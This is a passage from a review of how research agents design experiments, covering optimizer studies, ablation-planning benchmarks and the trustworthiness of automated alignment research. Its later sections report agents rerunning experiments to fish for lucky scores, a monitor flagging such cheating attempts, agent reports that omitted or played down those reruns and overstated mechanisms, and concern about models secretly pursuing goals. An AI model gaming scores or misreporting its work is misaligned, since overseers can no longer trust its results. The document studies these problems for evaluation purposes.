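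Ax, a standard Bayesian optimization program, served as a comparison. The table gives the median shortfall from the best possible result. The first two rows use a standard mathematical test function that has many bumps and came with no description of the problem. The other rows use simulated chemical reactions that came with a short description, and their shortfall is in percentage points of yield.

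| Task | Runs | Ax | Sara | LLAMBO | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 10 factors | 150 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 17.4 | 11.7 |
| Ackley, 20 factors | 200 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 17.7 | 15.1 |
| Suzuki | 40 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| Heck | 40 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 24.6 | 39.0 |
| Buchwald | 40 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 38.8 | 66.9 |
| Grignard | 40 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 36.6 | 22.5 |

Given a description, Sara starts in a promising region and then refines the settings with the optimizer's help. When Brunzema and colleagues withheld the descriptions, Sara converged at roughly the same rate as Ax, so its advantage comes from prior knowledge. However, they built the simulated reactions so that conditions close to the textbook ones are best, which may not be true in a real laboratory.

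Centaur, which won on Karpathy's script, does badly here. One likely reason is that CMA-ES needs many runs to learn the shape of its cloud, and it had about 335 in the first study but only 40 to 200 in this one. It also started from an expert's settings in the first study.

Brunzema and colleagues then hid the optimizer and gave the agent only a command line. The agent still beat LLAMBO and Centaur, using methods that resembled those from different periods in the history of experimental design. It often tuned one factor at a time, which worked well on the reactions because their factors act largely independently. Sometimes it fitted a quadratic to each factor separately and combined the best values. This is a response-surface method without the interaction terms. On the ridge above, it would move only from (5, 5) to (4.5, 4.5), while the full quadratic finds the peak. In one case, the agent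 wrote a complete Bayesian optimizer in plain Python.

The optimizer helped most on random surfaces with up to 16 interacting factors, where the full system clearly beat the agent alone. Results on famous test functions are harder to interpret. Although the researchers had renamed the factors and moved the peak, the agent without the optimizer recognized the Ackley function in all ten runs and used what it knew about the function's shape.

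### Supervising an optimizer in the laboratory

Real laboratories have problems that test functions don't, such as broken instruments and impossible settings. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Óptima, that writes a program to run Bayesian optimization, starts it, and steps in when something needs interpretation. In one campaign, it controlled a chemical reactor with seven factors. The best of the six varied experiments it chose to start with had a yield of 30.0%, and it reached 58.8% by the end of 23 valid experiments. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how much the agent added to what the optimizer would have achieved alone.

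In a second campaign, which reveals more about design, Óptima had to mix ethanol and a detergent so that a droplet would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. Its program recorded every failed experiment as 180 degrees, the worst possible result. The optimizer first proposed a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the equipment couldn't make. After this false result, its next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. Later, a shifted light caused two measurements to fail at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best mixtures so far. The program again recorded 180 degrees, which steered the optimizer away from the most promising region.

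When Óptima reviewed the results, it found the mistake in its program and proposed treating failed measurements as missing. It kept the 18 valid measurements and started a new campaign, in which the best angle was 68.1 degrees, compared with 71.4 for the best of the mixtures it had chosen at the very start. With one experiment left, the agent bypassed the optimizer, chose the highest possible ethanol content, and got 67.8. It concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach the target.

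Penalizing a failed run is sometimes right. Ferreira and colleagues gave every training run that exceeded the memory limit a terrible score, which led TPE to avoid such settings. The settings caused those crashes, whereas a shifted light gives no information about the mixture. An optimizer can't tell these cases apart, so a person or agent has to. In Óptima's case, the agent did so only after losing several experiments to the error.

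Óptima also corrected a poor choice of factors. In a search for porous materials, it had treated three components as independent, but only 420 of the 2,800 combinations could be built. After the first campaign, it replaced the three separate factors with a list of compatible combinations. In standard Bayesian optimization, the user chooses what to search over.

### Settling too early

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep searching after they find a decent solution. In one task, the model searches for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, it explores a tree in which some branches start well but lead nowhere. In the third, it sets a series of true-or-false values, and most of the score depends on getting one particular group right.

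The comparison methods take a few lines of code each. For the hidden curve, the method spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest close to the best one. With 36 queries, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score:

| | Hidden curve | Tree | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
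| Simple method | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The researchers built traps into these tasks and designed the simple methods to avoid them, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to real experiments. The hidden curve is close to the surface Box would choose to argue against using a grid, except that the peak is just wide enough to find. The models also had no optimizer to use, and they are at least a generation older than the best current ones.

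In the episodes that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined closely, a small Qwen model spent most of its queries around the first good hill, or followed a branch to its end even when the branch was poor. Splitting the same budget among several independent attempts and keeping the best result improved the scores. The researchers proved that this can't beat the best possible single search on these tasks, so the models' single searches must have been far from optimal. Periodically replacing the full history with a summary also helped. Both remedies are easy to build into a harness and don't require the model to know any statistics.

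## Writing the plan: ablations, levels and design software

Optimizers and keep-or-revert loops choose each run after seeing earlier results, but a researcher who has to defend a finished system usually plans a set of experiments in advance. In machine learning, that set normally includes an ablation study of the system's components. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) found that 48% of submissions from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had at least one review that mentioned ablations.

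### One factor at a time, backwards

The usual ablation study is an OFAT plan run in reverse. It starts with every component on and removes each one separately, instead of starting with everything off and adding each one separately. Both plans measure one conditional effect per component, but ablation measures it with all the other components on rather than off.

Suppose components A and B both prevent overfitting, and either one is enough. These are the system's accuracies, in percent:

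| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60 | 70 |
| With A | 70 | 70 |

Removing either A or B alone from the full system leaves accuracy at 70, so the ablation study makes both components look useless, but removing both would lower it by 10 points. Plain OFAT overestimates their combined effect. Adding either component alone to the baseline of 60 raises accuracy by 10 points, so OFAT predicts 80 for the pair, when the actual accuracy is 70.

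In Yates's notation, the two measurements of A differ by exactly the interaction:

ab − b = (a − (1)) + interaction

The interaction here is −10. When components do the same job, the interaction is negative and an ablation study underestimates their effects. It overestimates the effects of components that need each other. If A and B did nothing alone but together raised accuracy from 60 to 70, removing either would lower accuracy by 10 points, so the ablation study would attribute a total of 20 points to components that together added only 10.

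Real data from the document search program show the problem. The program scores 0.544 with damping and binary counts both on. Turning off damping alone leaves the score unchanged, and turning off binary counts alone raises it to 0.629. Neither seems worth keeping based on these results, but turning off both lowers the score to 0.384, the worst of the four.

The remedy is to remove components in pairs as well as singly. With five components, this takes 16 runs (the full system, five single removals and ten paired removals), the same number as a resolution V fractional factorial. The factorial estimates each two-factor interaction with a quarter of the variance of the removal plan, because every run contributes to every estimate. But it averages over many stripped-down systems that people may not want to use. That makes removals the better plan for deciding whether to delete a part of this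 particular system, though the factorial is better for learning whether a technique generally helps.

### Can models plan ablations?

In *AbGen*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models the background, method and main results of a language-processing paper and asked them to design an ablation of one named module. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 on importance, soundness and consistency with the paper. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for human experts and 4.77 for the papers' own ablations. It trailed the human experts most on consistency, scoring 4.00 to their 4.93. A design loses consistency points if, for example, it contradicts the paper's baseline.

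Comments of at most 50 words from a researcher raised the soundness of 20 failed GPT-4o designs from 2.0 to 4.6 and their consistency from 2.1 to 4.2. The researchers had picked these designs for their low scores, so a second attempt without comments would probably have improved them too. But the revised designs also beat GPT-4o's averages in the main test, which were 3.91 for soundness and 3.67 for consistency. This suggests that the comments caused part of the improvement.

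AblationBench leaves the choice of components to the model. In one task, the model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations. In the other, it reads a full submission and proposes two ablations that are missing. A panel of language models checks the proposals against the ablations that the authors ran or the reviewers requested. In the benchmark's 2026 revision, the best model, GPT-5.4, found 52% of the authors' ablations and 37% of those the reviewers requested. Models found ablations that remove a component more often than ablations that replace one. For replacements, they tended to suggest changing a numerical setting instead of substituting a different mechanism.

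Ten doctoral students scored 0.66 on the first task, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The score combines the share of proposed ablations that match the paper's with the share of the paper's ablations that were found. The students did better partly because they proposed fewer ablations. Half of the papers have three or fewer, but models tended to propose a fixed number regardless, so some of their proposals were bound not to match.

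### Credit for combinations

Neither benchmark is designed to reward testing components in combination. AbGen names a single module, so it doesn't prompt a model to remove two. Its experts could still rate a joint test highly, because they score each design before seeing the original and can only adjust their ratings afterwards.

AblationBench gives credit for a combination only if the authors or a reviewer had the same idea. One paper in the collection, on pre-training networks for graph data, includes two ablations that each remove two parts together, so a model gets credit for proposing them. Another paper introduces two smoothing techniques, one for labels and one for features. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 suggested testing each technique alone and both together, which would show whether they interact. This gets no credit because the comparison is not among the ablations recorded for the paper.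 The annotators recorded only experiments that the authors called ablations, so a combination tested under another name would not count either.

A similar case arose in the reviewer task. A paper made two changes to a method for detecting whether a model had trained on particular data. Llama 3.1 proposed testing each change without the other, which no reviewer had asked for. Adding these two runs to those of the original method and the fully changed one would complete a factorial design, with all four combinations tested.

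Such cases seem uncommon. When Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals by hand, 58 matched the authors' ablations and only 7 of the others were valuable. The benchmark therefore probably misses few of this model's valuable proposals, but it could underrate a model that plans better than the authors did.

### SCOPE: planning a whole paper's experiments

*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests complete plans with SCOPE, a benchmark released in August 2026. SCOPE gives a model the research questions, related work and method from one of 300 machine-learning papers, but none of the experiments. The model writes its own plan, and GPT-5.2 scores it against the original.

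High-level planning covers the main experiment, the ablations and further analyses, such as measurements of running cost. Low-level configuration covers the datasets, the rival methods and the metrics. Each of these six parts is worth up to 5 points, and a serious fault, such as inventing a dataset, reduces that part's score to zero.

| | Planning (of 15) | Configuration (of 15) | Total (of 30) | Total with web search |
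|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 11.8 | 6.8 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 18.2 | 16.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.8 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Grok-4 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 13.1 |

The average over all models and modes was 14.81. Liu, Wu and colleagues call configuration the bottleneck because it scored 2.78 points below planning on average. The scoring rules probably account for some of this gap. The planning scores ignore which datasets a plan names, while the configuration scores depend heavily on naming the ones in the original paper. A model that misses all the main datasets but picks sensible alternatives gets 1 point out of 5. Several datasets often suit the same question, so a low score does not necessarily mean a bad choice.

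SCOPE's configuration scores also leave out much of what an experimental designer would call choosing levels. If a plan sets the learning rate to 0.1 when the original used 0.005, the judge is told to apply the penalty to configuration, not planning, but none of the three configuration scores covers numerical settings. The scoring rules don't mention seeds or repeated runs either. A plan could therefore score well with badly chosen levels and a single run of each condition.

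The ablation score mostly rewards one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) designs. The prompt calls for a version of the system with each key module removed or replaced, and the rules favour changing a single variable. A plan that matches the original ablations perfectly gets 4 points, and only a better one gets 5. A factorial ablation could in principle earn the fifth point, but a model that just follows the prompt won't propose one. Claude averaged 3.99 for ablations, which is good evidence that it can write conventional ones.

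Simply adding web search had inconsistent effects, and it made plans clearly worse for only one of the seven models, GPT-5.2. That model's total fell by 1.45 points, because lower scores in all three planning categories outweighed gains of about 0.2 in each configuration category. Grok-4 improved slightly, and the other five models' totals did not change significantly. Search also nearly doubled DeepSeek's rate of serious faults, from 7.7% to 14%, but reduced Kimi's from 13.3% to 9.3%.

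Models did better with a harness that has them search for datasets and rival methods first, then design the experiments with those choices fixed. GPT-5.2's score rose to 20.47, and all six models tested scored higher than they had with search alone. Separating the stages alone brought GPT-5.2 to 18.51, letting it work in many small steps with editing tools added 1.80, and written rules of good practice added only 0.16. The full harness allows up to 120 steps for the two stages, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

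The models in AbGen, AblationBench and SCOPE all predate GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Fable models, so these scores don't show how well the strongest current models plan.

### Ten requests with known answers

Comparing a plan with one published paper makes it hard to tell a mistake from a reasonable alternative. Lorite-Mora (2026), in *RoboFACTS*, avoided this problem by writing ten requests in plain language and deciding on the correct design for each before giving the requests to any model. Two of the requests were deliberately impossible. The other eight were for experiments with a simulated drone or with a simple program that sends messages.

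Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each request in two ways. In one, the model declared the factors, levels and number of repeats in short files, and the RoboFACTS software worked out the runs. In the other, the model wrote a script to run the whole experiment. For the eight possible requests, all 32 declarations matched the correct design, compared with 27 of 32 scripts.

Four of the five failures came from one request, which asked for every combination of world, mission and altitude. Each request had four script answers, two from each model, so every script for this one failed. The declaration format makes such a request easy because the model lists the levels of each factor and the software generates the combinations. With two worlds, two missions and three altitudes, the model lists seven levels and the software produces 12 conditions. A script has to generate all 12, pass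 the right settings to the simulator each time and record which condition it ran.

The failures don't show that the models misunderstood factorial designs. Three of Haiku's scripts could not run, which is a programming fault. Sonnet's two failed scripts could run but did not match the requested design. The reported p-value of 0.031 also assumes that the 32 pairs of answers are independent, but the failures cluster in two requests. Counting each request once gives a p-value of 0.25, so the advantage of declarations may not extend to other requests.

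The software can also check declarations before anything runs. One script flew the drone at 4 metres instead of 1 and reported no error. The RoboFACTS software rejects a plan that uses an undeclared altitude. When given impossible requests, the models refused in 6 of 8 cases when writing declarations, but in only 3 of 8 when writing scripts.

In every case, the request already specified the design. Correctly turning "every combination" into a factorial shows that a model can write out that design, but not that it would produce one when given only a research question.

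### Leaving the design to software

Some systems have the language model call a program that generates standard designs. *A Chromatographic Process Design and Optimization Platform Powered by Large Language Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ChromR, which develops methods for purifying chemical mixtures. One of its agents reads a request and runs Python code to produce the matching table of experiments. It can generate central composite and Box-Behnken designs. Both use three or more levels per factor, but Box-Behnken designs never set every factor to an extreme at once, so they are useful when such combinations are unsafe or impossible.

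The researchers chose a third kind of design, a definitive screening design, for purifying an extract of ginkgo leaves. It uses three levels per factor and arranges the runs in mirror-image pairs, so that a factor set high in one run is set low in its partner. This keeps main effects separate from two-factor interactions and from curvature, although the interactions remain partly aliased with one another. The six factors were the flow rate and duration of each of three stages. Two dummy factors and three extra centre runs brought the total to 20.

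The researchers specified the type of design, the dummy factors and the extra runs, and the software filled in the table. The researchers later told the system to analyse the results by stepwise regression. The language model had recommended starting conditions based on its knowledge of chemistry, and these became the centre of the design. All four runs at the centre met the required purity, even though each used a different batch of extract.

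The plan worked well for its purpose. Tang and colleagues used the fitted equations to choose settings for two new batches, and all eight predictions of purity and output were within 13% of the measured values. But the plan would have been a poor choice for estimating every interaction, because 20 runs can't determine the 28 coefficients of a full quadratic.

For the same six factors, a standard Box-Behnken design takes 54 runs, compared with 80 for a central composite design. Software can produce any of these tables without error. Choosing among them requires knowing whether the aim is to screen factors or map a surface, which interactions are likely to be small, which combinations are impossible and how many runs the budget allows. A test of that skill would give an agent this information without naming a design, then measure how well the agent's chosen runs answer the question.

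The closest evidence so far comes from Brunzema and colleagues' agent, which often fell back on tuning one factor at a time when it had no optimizer.

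## What this means for trusting automated alignment and machine-learning research

An agent's study usually ends with a recipe (a set of changes to some training procedure) and a score. Readers may conclude that the recipe scores higher than the starting point, that a particular component caused the gain, and that the gain will hold under other conditions. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which scores the finished recipe on data not used in the search, but it supports some of these conclusions better than others.

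| Claim | Design faults that undermine it | What a held-out test can catch |
|---|---|---|
| This recipe scores higher | Reporting the best of many noisy scores, tuning to one set of test questions, unequal training time | The first two, if nobody selects on the held-out score |
| This component caused the gain | Changing several things at once, single runs, ignored interactions | None of these |
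| The gain will hold elsewhere | Testing on one model, one data set or one benchmark | Failures under the conditions it covers |

A held-out test can't verify the second claim because it scores the recipe as a whole. A recipe with one useful component and six useless ones gets the same score as the useful component alone. Success at finding a good recipe also doesn't imply knowledge of causes. The numerical methods in WhatWorkedBench often picked the best setting while misjudging the effects, and many agents in Causal Discovery Bench never ran the comparison that would have isolated a cause.

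### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, makes all three claims to some degree. Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, reward hacking, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

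For each failure, four agents first survey the literature. Five others then search for methods in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a method, writes a description of it, and trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scores the result and posts it to a shared leaderboard, which all five agents read before their next proposal. The program scores about 150 methods in a typical search.

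The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculates the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 25%, and a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero. The agents never see the test questions, and a monitoring model rejects code that trains on benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model.

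### The recipes do improve the scores

In its announcement, Anthropic says that between 26% and 96% of the safety gap was closed, depending on the failure. The lower figure matches the sycophancy search's result on the benchmarks it was optimizing, so these are probably search scores, which the winner's curse inflates. If a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 150 equally good methods had independent errors of that size, the top scorer would be overrated by about 9 points. The actual bias should be smaller, since all methods answer the same questions and the score combines several benchmarks.

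The held-out results don't have this problem. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. If the methods were useless, that would happen about once in a thousand times. Most methods also did better in Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the replies. Nobody selected methods by their Petri scores in the main study, so those results don't have the problem either.

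The evidence that the winning recipe is better than its rivals is weaker. On deception, the winner had a Petri score of 5.65, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard had 5.42. Lower scores are safer, and each is uncertain by about 0.6. The agents seem to have found many recipes that help, but the ranking near the top may not be very informative.

The recipes also appear to weaken instruction-following, a loss that the study's own check was too lenient to catch. A method fails the check only if its 95% interval on a capability test lies entirely below the untrained model's, which on the instruction-following test requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on this test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. An ordinary test of the difference between two scores requires a drop only 1/√2 as large, or about 8 to 9 points, and would have flagged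 all five. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing their check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

### Testing under other conditions

The third claim has fairly good support, within limits. The researchers applied the chosen recipes to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the held-out gains persisted.

They also showed how badly a narrower search can generalize. When agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but closed only 2.0% on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on another. In three larger searches on jailbreaks, each optimizing a different benchmark, the best methods barely changed the average score on the tests that the search had not optimized. Fisher's argument for a wider inductive basis applies here, because an agent that must improve several different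 tests at once has less room to exploit the peculiarities of one.

Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive everything that happens to a model before release, in particular extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An earlier Anthropic experiment gives reason for caution. In it, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. According to The Decoder, the best method recovered 94% of the possible gain on mathematics but only 47% on code, and the gains did not carry over to production.

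The new study includes one trial closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent optimized the same Petri score that the researchers reported, so this result lacks the separate test that makes the main experiments convincing.

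### What made the recipes work?

There is much less evidence for the second claim. The winning recipe for deception mixes six kinds of training examples, gives extra weight to two of them, and restricts training to one part of the network. Some examples come in pairs that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The agent wrote in its description that this forces the model to respond to truth and not just to the presence of added text. The harness freezes each description before the agent sees any result, so the agent can't invent a new rationale afterwards. But the rationale still needs to be tested, and none of the study's ablations removes a component from a finished recipe.

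Instead, the ablations restrict the search. On sycophancy, the researchers limited what kinds of method the agents could propose:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |
| Imitation of example answers, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Imitation only, with public data | 6.0% |
| Imitation only, with any permitted data | 4.5% |

In self-distillation, a model learns to match the answer probabilities of another version of itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the data. Each row is a single search, and they found elsewhere that repeated searches on this task can differ by several points. Still, the conclusion is plausible. They ran three other searches on the same task to test parts of the harness. Those searches allowed any objective and closed between 17.1% and 29.4%. Of all seven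 searches, the two limited to imitation closed the least, which would happen by chance one time in 21.

That supports a claim about which tools a search needs, but it doesn't show which parts of the winning recipe improve its score. Some may have no effect. The agents' methods grew more complex during every search, but among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed.

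*Knowing the Store* (2026), a paper on memory systems for agents, gives an example of a direct test. The paper's redesign of a system changed an index and two parts of a prompt at once, and a factorial experiment then estimated the effect of each change separately. The index change raised the score by 0.198 (95% interval 0.152 to 0.242). The prompt changes had effects of +0.013 and −0.019, and both intervals included zero.

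### Retesting seven stacked changes

Suppose an agent has stacked seven changes, A to G, and the result passes a held-out test. A full factorial would take 128 runs, but a fractional design can check the components in 8 or 16. Each entry below lists the changes that are switched on in one run:

| 8-run plan | Mirror-image runs, added for the 16-run plan |
|---|---|
| A B C D E F G | None |
| A B D | C E F G |
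| A C E | B D F G |
| B C F | A D E G |
| A F G | B C D E |
| B E G | A C D F |
| C D G | A B E F |
| D E F | A B C G |

The 8-run plan has resolution III. Each change is on in four runs and off in the other four, so subtracting the average result of the "off" runs from that of the "on" runs estimates its main effect. But each estimate also includes half the sum of three of the 21 two-factor interactions. For A, these are B with D, C with E, and F with G.

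Adding the mirror-image runs gives resolution IV. The same interactions enter with the opposite sign in those runs, so they cancel when the experimenter combines the two halves. For example, suppose B and D do the same job, so that either one adds 10 points and both together also add 10. The other five changes do nothing.

| Change | True main effect | Estimate from 8 runs | Estimate from 16 runs |
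|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C, E, F and G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 8 runs, A seems to lower the score by 5 points, and the experimenter would remove it for the wrong reason. With 16, all the main-effect estimates are right, and the data also reveal an interaction. It could be between B and D, C and E, or F and G, because the design aliases those three interactions with one another. B and D are the most likely pair because only they have main effects. Three more runs would settle the question: the full recipe without B, without D, and without both.

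Noise also limits what these plans can detect. If one run has standard deviation σ, each estimated effect has a standard error of 0.71σ in the 8-run plan and 0.5σ in the 16-run plan. Removing the seven changes one at a time from the full recipe also takes 8 runs, but the standard error is 1.41σ. For a training script with a σ of 0.004, the experimenter would have to run the whole 16-run plan about eight times for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.002. The 8-run plan also can't provide an estimate of σ, so the experimenter has to get one from repeated runs.

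Neither plan works directly if one change edits code that another introduced, because some combinations then don't exist. The simplest solution is to treat such changes as a single factor. Both plans also test only one model and one set of benchmarks, so they don't support the third claim.

A designed experiment takes little processor time when the effects are large compared with the noise. At 30 minutes per run, 16 runs take eight hours, about a tenth of the processor time that one of Anthropic's searches uses to train 150 methods. A 24-run Plackett-Burman design plus its mirror image would test the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found in about four hours, at five minutes per run.

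### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers trained every idea with three seeds, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. By Anthropic's figures, it was 20% better on deception.

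But the people submitted an idea once and never saw a result, whereas an agent whose first attempt failed could adjust and try again. This difference matters most for the capability check. On three failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. The agents also had many more attempts, with 150 methods per failure against about four human ideas. If human and agent scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average.

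Cheap attempts are an advantage, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would supply promising methods, and people would refine those methods.

Thirty searches that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This comparison is better controlled than a single-run ablation and provides stronger evidence. It suggests that current agents don't need a human idea to start from on tasks of this kind.

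### Is a measurable task a safe place to start?

Chen and colleagues argue that fixing these failures is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. An agent can be wrong about why its fix works and still produce a safer model, as long as the benchmark measures the right thing.

They contrast their tasks with those discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Bowkis's team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, is concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The main example is estimating how likely it is that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely measure this by releasing the model and waiting for harm, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence and judge how much weight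 to give each piece. According to Bowkis and colleagues, agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work.

One of their reasons is that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Another is that agents make mistakes people wouldn't look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. The experimenter wants to learn how the model behaves when unobserved but has accidentally changed that condition in every run. More replication would therefore make the result more precise without correcting the error.

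Their argument about correlated evidence has a simple statistical form. If n studies each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Agents that share weights and training data may well make correlated errors, in which case anyone who counts their studies as independent will be far too confident. If the correlation is 0.2, a hundred studies give about as much information as five independent ones, and further studies add almost nothing.

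The line between the two kinds of task is less sharp than Chen and colleagues' argument implies. Language models grade some of their benchmarks, and Claude models serve as researcher, code monitor, Petri auditor and Petri judge. A blind spot common to Claude models could therefore affect both the recipes and the tests. People also chose and checked the benchmarks, which is the hardest part of the work to supervise. The case for automation is good where a failure is well understood and easy to measure, but, as Chen and colleagues accept, it doesn't extend to deciding whether the measurements together show that a model is safe.

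### Claims that go beyond the experiments

A monitor in Anthropic's study flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. In 26 of these, the agent ran the same model again hoping for a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, saw the same behaviour in a harder test called InnovationEval. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training language models. The standard for comparison was a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a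 generous reading, but only 15% at equal training time, because its method slowed training.

Both agents overstated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and selecting lucky scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report left its reruns out. Both reports also gave the new mechanisms too much credit, describing them in detail although they had little or no demonstrated effect, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them.

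Reruns do harm only when only the best result counts, as on a leaderboard that ranks single scores. A harness could remove the incentive to rerun for a high score by averaging all runs of a method, and reruns would then improve the estimate. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a similar restriction on an agent that looks for unusual behaviour in language models. The agent must choose its statistical test before it collects any data on a hypothesis, and the harness keeps that test fixed in later rounds.

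InnovationEval covers only one demanding technique. The human method was chosen as the standard of comparison because it had succeeded, while many other human ideas presumably failed. Even so, newer models did not do much better. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique without attribution, but still fell short of the original result.

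*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It had language models design experiments on eight research problems while a fixed coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is evidence for the first claim, because TasteVal sets the problem in advance and measures the score that the experiments lead to. It suggests that the strongest agents now search well when they have a clear target, though they may still struggle to invent a technique or explain one.

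Agents' written reports do worse when somebody checks them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two case studies in which agents worked on questions from unpublished conference papers and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results. The agents handled the engineering but struggled with other essential parts of research. Both of the agents' papers were rejected, and R&D World quotes one reviewer as saying the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

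ResearchArena, the framework behind the 117 agent-written papers whose single-seed experiments were discussed earlier, lets reviewers compare each paper with its code and results. Scores fell sharply when they did, and no paper met the standard of a leading conference. Zhang and colleagues identify experimental rigour as the main weakness. Besides underpowered experiments, they found invented results and experiments that didn't match the plan. The paper contradicted the underlying files in 5% of cases for Codex and 77% for Kimi Code. A held-out test of the final program would miss such contradictions because the program can work well even when the paper misdescribes it.

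Outside checks of this kind are still rare. Ding and colleagues' survey includes nine systems that ran a complete research loop on their own. Only one of them had external validation built into the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

### Certifying a discovery

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose an audit called the Discovery Certification Protocol. It has three stages:

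1. Score the agent's result on sealed data and confirm a useful improvement.
2. Give fresh copies of the agent the same starting information but no new experimental results, and see whether any of them reaches the same score.
3. Let some copies see true experimental feedback and others neutral messages, and compare how they do.

The second stage tests whether the experiments were needed at all. If none of n attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the chance that a new attempt would succeed is

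1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted risk of error. With 96 failures and an α of 0.01, the limit is 4.7%.

Two tasks with real data, one on yacht hulls and one on radar signals, passed the first two stages with no successes in 96 attempts each. As in WhatWorkedBench, the agent had to fill in a table of 16 scores. It started with two, measured eight and predicted the remaining six. The fresh copies had only the original two scores, so it is unsurprising that none matched a table with ten true values. This confirms that the measurements were necessary, but not that the agent chose them well. A more informative control would give the copies eight scores chosen at random.

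When fresh copies of the agent could take their own measurements, they reached the original score in 9 of 30 attempts on the yacht task and 16 of 30 on the radar task. The certified yacht result was therefore better than the agent usually achieves. The third stage was inconclusive for both tasks, one because of an incomplete record and the other because of statistical uncertainty.

The protocol mainly strengthens the first claim. Its third stage is a proper causal test, similar in purpose to shuffling an agent's results, but it tests the effect of the feedback the agent received. A recipe could pass all three stages even if several of its components were useless, and the audit doesn't require the recipe to work on a different model.

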